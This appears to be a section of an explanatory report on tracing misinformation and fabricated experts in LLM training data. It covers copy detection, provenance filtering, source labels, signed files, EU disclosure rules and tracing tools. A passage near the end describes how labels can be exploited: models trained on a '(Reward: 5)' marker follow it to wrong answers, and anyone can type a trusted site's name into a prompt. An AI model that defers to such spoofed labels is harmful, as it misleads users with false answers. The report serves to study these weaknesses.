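Fifty articles with the same claim may have one origin, even if they share no sentences. Deduplication software such as MinHash misses these copies because it compares wording. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava compared facts instead. Their method relies on the principle that sources with the same mistakes probably have a common origin, as in the earlier example of the ten animals in Cumbria.

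Suppose that two websites list facts about the same things, such as the authors of books, and that each is right 80% of the time. For every fact there are ten possible false values, all equally likely. If the sites are independent, both give the true value with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and both give the same false value with probability 0.2² / 10 = 0.004. Now suppose instead that one site copies 80% of its facts from the other and finds the rest itself. Then

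P(same true value) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768
P(same false value) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.1608.

Dividing the probabilities under copying by those under independence gives the likelihood ratios.

| What the two sites give | If independent | If one copies | Ratio in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.004 | 0.1608 | 40 |
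| Different values | 0.356 | 0.0712 | 0.2 |

If we start with a 10% probability of copying, one shared mistake raises it to 82% and a second raises it to over 99%. Ten shared true values with no disagreements would raise it from 10% to only 41%.

*GhostCite* reports a real case in which sixteen papers at three conferences cited "AugMix", a well-known paper on image recognition, under the same wrong title. Google Scholar lists 220 citations of that version. It is very unlikely that so many authors made the same mistake independently, rather than copying each other or using the same faulty record.

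The calculation assumes that we know which values are false, but usually we don't. Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava's software therefore starts with a guess about which values are true, and uses it to estimate how accurate each source is and which sources copy. It then gives copied votes less weight, revises the guess, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing. In a test on listings from online bookshops, it identified the books' authors correctly more often than a simple majority vote did.

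A shared error is weaker evidence of copying when it is a common misconception. If everyone who gets a fact wrong chooses the same false value, two independent sites share it with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and the ratio falls from 40 to about 4. Language models create the same difficulty, since two content farms that each ask Claude for a volcano expert may both publish the name Elena Vasquez without copying each other. Their agreement still isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the same model. If no other page contradicts an invented claim about an obscure subject, the software has no basis for classifying it as false, so it can't identify the copies as a shared mistake.

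Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied part of this approach to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). Their software extracted 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from which they estimated the accuracy of 119 million web pages. Their model separates a page's own mistakes from extraction errors, which would otherwise make a reliable page with an awkward layout look untrustworthy. The resulting scores differed greatly from rankings based on links. For example, popular gossip sites ranked high for links but low for accuracy.

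The method scores a page on the accuracy of facts that can be checked elsewhere. A content farm that paraphrases genuine news could therefore score well and still quote an invented gardener, whose advice may contain no fact simple enough to extract. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues also did not try to detect copying between sites, because existing methods could not handle billions of sources. FineWeb's filters don't perform either kind of analysis.

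## Filtering and weighting training text by provenance

Nobody can check every expert quoted in billions of documents, so developers might choose training text by its provenance, such as which website published it and when. They can exclude text from doubtful sources, or label each document with its source and hope that the model learns which sources to rely on. Exclusion could remove a lot of machine-written text, but it would miss an invented gardener quoted in a national newspaper. Researchers have tested source labels almost entirely for their effect on general performance, so it isn't known whether the labels protect a model from fabricated authorities.

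### Excluding text by date

The simplest rule is to train only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the web contained hardly any machine-written text. Its success depends on which date the developer uses. Most pages have no publication date in their code, and stated dates are easy to forge. The backdated Zenodo papers carry dates from 2020 to 2023, so a filter based on stated dates would let many of them in. The date on which a crawler saved a page is much safer. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2021 can't contain text written in 2026, as long as the developer uses the saved copy and doesn't fetch the page again. Filtering by crawl date also excludes old books and papers that libraries have only recently put online.

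Excluding text written since chatbots appeared would not remove older fabrications, such as the Levitt Institute and Alan MacMasters, the supposed inventor of the toaster. In *GhostCite*, invalid citations were more than half as common in 2020–2024 as in 2025, so excluding recent papers would only roughly halve their rate.

The filter also leaves the model's knowledge out of date. By December 2026, a model trained only on older text would have missed four years of events. A search tool could fill the gap, but only with the recent pages that the developer had wanted to avoid. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, mention a system that trains separate sub-models on text from different periods and chooses between them by the date of the question. As a compromise, a similar system could use old text for settled subjects and newer text only for recent events.

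### Trusted and blocked websites

Developers can also exclude whole websites. A blocklist could start with the sites Jean-Marc Manach has identified, but it would soon be out of date because new content farms keep appearing. Existing sites can change hands too. The volcano website that now credits its research to Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen was once a genuine resource, and a list of trusted sites based on past reputation would still include it.

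A list of trusted sites is stricter because it excludes everything that nobody has approved. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found that the most common 2% of domains supplied 65% of the text in DCLM, the open dataset described earlier, so a developer could cover most of the text by reviewing a small share of the domains. The other 35% came from domains with no more than about 100 documents each. Excluding these would remove many small-business sites with machine-written text, but also specialists' blogs and local clubs' websites. Minority languages would probably lose the most, because some may have no large websites and reviewers may be unable to read the small ones.

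Press Gazette found invented experts in newspapers and magazines that count as trusted sites. A single rating per newspaper also hides differences between subjects, since NeoMam could trace a larger share of the experts in finance articles than in gardening ones. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark built on real news outlets, a source's credibility likewise depended on the claim, which a single score can't show.

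Licensed and curated collections also contain fabricated authorities. A newspaper's archive contains the same invented experts as its website, and it may keep stories that the website has deleted. Archives of academic papers contain phantom references. With a licence, though, the developer knows who supplied the text and could require the publisher to pass on corrections.

### Putting the source's name in front of the text

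A developer can keep doubtful sources in the pretraining data and begin each document with its source. If text from one website often helps the model predict other text, the model might learn to absorb more from that website. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar effect in finetuning, where one random tag marked accurate definitions and another marked inaccurate ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used artificial biographies to test labels in pretraining. One-eighth of the training tokens described a limited set of people, and the model saw each fact about them 100 times. The rest were junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. The researchers then estimated how many bits of information about the first group the model had stored per parameter.

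Adding junk to the training text cut the amount of knowledge a model stored from useful biographies to about a twentieth of what it stored without junk, even though it saw each fact equally often. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, the model stored about half as much as without junk. They compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph. The training included no explanation of the token, so the model must have learned from the text itself that the token marked material worth learning.

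The junk was useless but did not contradict the useful biographies. The experiment therefore shows that a label can help a model find facts among noise, but not that it helps a model reject a false claim. In another version, the junk described only 1,000 people over and over, and it did no harm even without labels. A false claim that fifty websites repeat is more like this repetitive junk. It would take up little of the model's capacity, but the repetition would help the model learn it.

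Gao and colleagues tried labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the domain name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document and trained the model to predict only the document. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. They call the method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after training on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

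TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, is the closest of the ten tests to a test of false claims. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the researchers trained each model only once and used at most 1,000 questions per test, so chance could shift each score by a point or two. An ordinary model trained on more text reached 37.8%. The questions concern widespread myths rather than claims from particular unreliable websites, so even a clear improvement would be weak evidence about invented experts.

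It is also unclear whether the model learned which sources were reliable. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well. The model could still have learned this from the strings, because they showed which documents came from the same site. But labels that gave only a document's topic, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may organise its knowledge better without learning anything about the quality of sources.

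### How well the results hold up

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several labels using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The table gives average scores on nine tests, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.8% |
| Rounded quality score | 46.6% |
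| Topic and format | 46.7% |
| Web address and rounded quality score | 46.1% |

The model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. But without worked examples in the prompt, its final score was 46.9%, hardly better than the ordinary model's 46.7%. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a similar pattern in artificial languages, where labels helped with long prompts but hurt with short ones. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi could not reproduce the benefit of MeCo, possibly because they used different data and test software.

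*Beyond URLs* reports that quality scores helped when they were given to one decimal place instead of rounded to whole numbers. These finer scores saved as much training text as web addresses did, but using both brought no further gain by the end of training. However, the scores measure educational value rather than accuracy.

*MAPLE* (2026) kept source information in news text and found a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose answers depend on the country. It proposes adding publication dates, which might help a model tell outdated facts from current ones. None of these pretraining experiments tested whether labels make a model less likely to believe false claims planted on some websites. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, describes the models trained with source labels so far as small proofs of concept without modern post-training.

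Labels could also create a new weakness if models rely on them too much. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, finetuned open models on multiple-choice questions where the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time on a common-sense test. Without the note, the models still answered most questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

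That label marked an answer instead of a document's source, but the risk is similar. In pretraining, the crawler records the address, so outsiders can't easily forge it, though a *Forbes* article quoting an invented expert would still be labeled "forbes.com". In a prompt, anyone can type the name of a trusted site. Gao and colleagues even improved their model's answers to general-knowledge questions by starting the prompt with "factquizmaster.com", a website they had made up.

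### Training a model to cite its sources

A developer could go further and train a model to name the document it learned a fact from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with 100,000 short documents about made-up people. They gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, inserted it after every sentence, and trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on these documents. They then finetuned the model on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier.

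On questions about the other half, the model gave the right answer 88.8% of the time. Its first choice of identifier was then correct 47.3% of the time, or 39.8% when the identifiers were random numbers. The researchers forced the model to choose an existing identifier, so it could cite the wrong document but could not invent a reference.

Repeating the identifiers increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting the identifier only at the beginning or end of each document added less text but failed, unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. The researchers suggest using the method only for sources that developers already consider reliable, such as Wikipedia, but a model trained that way could not name the content farm from which it had learned a false claim. Each fact in the experiment appeared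 in only one document, whereas a claim on the web may have fifty copies, and citing one of them would not reveal where the claim began.

### Signed files and public summaries

A file's creator can also supply its provenance record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for "Content Credentials". Software attaches a record of a file's origin and edits, together with a hash (a short code computed from the file's contents), and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and the hash no longer matches if someone later alters the file. OpenAI combines Content Credentials with watermarks for images and audio and with public tools for checking them.

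A valid signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. If a newspaper signs an article that quotes an invented expert, the signature will be valid even though the quotation is false. Credentials could help more with portraits, because a record from an image generator would show that an expert's photograph is synthetic. But anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, so a missing credential doesn't show that a photograph is real. A pipeline that extracts only a page's text, like FineWeb's, would also discard the credentials.

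Dataset documentation lets outsiders see which websites a model learned from. Open datasets such as FineWeb-Edu keep the web address of every document. For closed models, the European Union's AI Act now requires a public summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list large public datasets, the names of the developer's crawlers, the collection period, and the top 10% of domains the developer took text from. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Models released since August 2025 need a summary immediately, and older ones need one by August 2027. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

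Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI companies get new EU template to disclose content used for training* that the template ranks domains by how much content the developer took from them. A large content farm could therefore appear near the top. The 18 sites that He and Govindan found publishing under fictitious authors had about 16,000 posts each, and in DCLM a domain with over 1,000 documents is among the top 0.2%. A paint shop's blog with 30 articles by an invented art therapist would probably be too small to be listed.

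So far, developers have disclosed much less than this. AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by August 2026 and believed another 20 were missing. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer named the websites it crawls, and that most of those who used Common Crawl did not state which version. Without the version, nobody can tell which snapshot to search for known fabrications. The list of missing summaries in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Some of these summaries may be legitimately absent, because the rules let one summary cover several models with the same training content.

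The EU could not enforce the rules until August 2026, so these results describe an early stage. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. California has a similar law, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data only in general terms.

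### Tracing an answer to its source

If a developer publishes a model's training data, people can search it after the model produces a false claim. OLMoTrace finds every passage in an answer that appears word for word in the data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the model produces the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. A user can open a matching document, read the sentence in context, and usually follow a link to the original page. If the claim came from an invented expert, the document might name that expert even though the answer did not.

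Exact matching fails when the model rephrases what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this with code. After the researchers renamed variables, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupted the match. A rephrased claim about compost tea would cause the same problem.

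Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested methods for tracing a model's answers to their sources without exact matches. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, along with paraphrases and decoys. A decoy covered the same subject as an article but lacked or altered the facts needed to answer questions about it. The researchers trained nine open models on this text and asked them questions about it. Some questions were plain, and others contained substituted words, role-play or irrelevant text.

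The best of 11 standard search methods ranked a correct source among its top ten results 37.3% of the time. A ranking model trained for the task, using both the text and the language model's internal activity, did so 52.2% of the time. The search covered only a few thousand articles and their variants, whereas OLMo 2's training data has 3.2 billion documents, so tracing a claim to an ordinary web page would probably be much harder.

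### How retractions and corrections reach a model

Retracting a paper does not change models that have already learned from it. Unless developers retrain or edit those models, the retraction can affect their answers only through search.

If a newspaper deletes an article that quotes an invented expert, even models trained afterward may learn from it, because copies from earlier crawls remain and a dataset like FineWeb can include several of them.

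Correcting a false quotation in an article may work better than deleting the article. *Olmo 3* kept the newest version from each group of duplicates. If an editor replaced the quotation and left the rest of the article unchanged, the deduplication software would probably treat the two versions as duplicates and keep the corrected one. A deleted article has no newer version, so the software would keep the last copy with the false quotation. A retraction notice on a separate page would be a separate document, so the original paper would also stay in the dataset.

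In the finetuning experiments, corrected text worked better than warnings, so an editor who rewrites a false sentence will probably help later models more than one who adds a note above it. Developers could also check the papers in their datasets against retraction lists before each training run, but this would catch only retracted papers, and journals had corrected hardly any of the papers in the *Lancet* audit.

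### Filtering search results instead

A search tool can apply the same provenance rules when somebody asks a question, and the operator can change them without retraining the model. If Press Gazette exposes a fake expert, the operator can block pages that quote that expert within hours. The tool can also check whether a journal has retracted a paper, or look up a gas engineer in the professional register. These checks would be impractical for every document in a pretraining corpus, but a search may return only ten pages. Mistakes are also quicker to fix. If the tool wrongly rejects a small Welsh-language website, the operator can restore it the same day, whereas a site wrongly left out of the training data can't be added until the next training run.

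Removing a doubtful page works better than labelling it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests in which researchers corrupted search results, labelled their reliability, and told models to consider the labels. One model used the false information 81.9% of the time without labels and 78.0% of the time with the label "Low". Naming the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X made almost no difference to that model.

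Search filters work less well on obscure subjects. When bixonimania, the invented eye disease, was new, a strict filter would have left the model with no sources, and the model should then have answered that no reliable source describes the disease. But if its training data included the invented papers, it might have described the disease anyway from what it learned in training.
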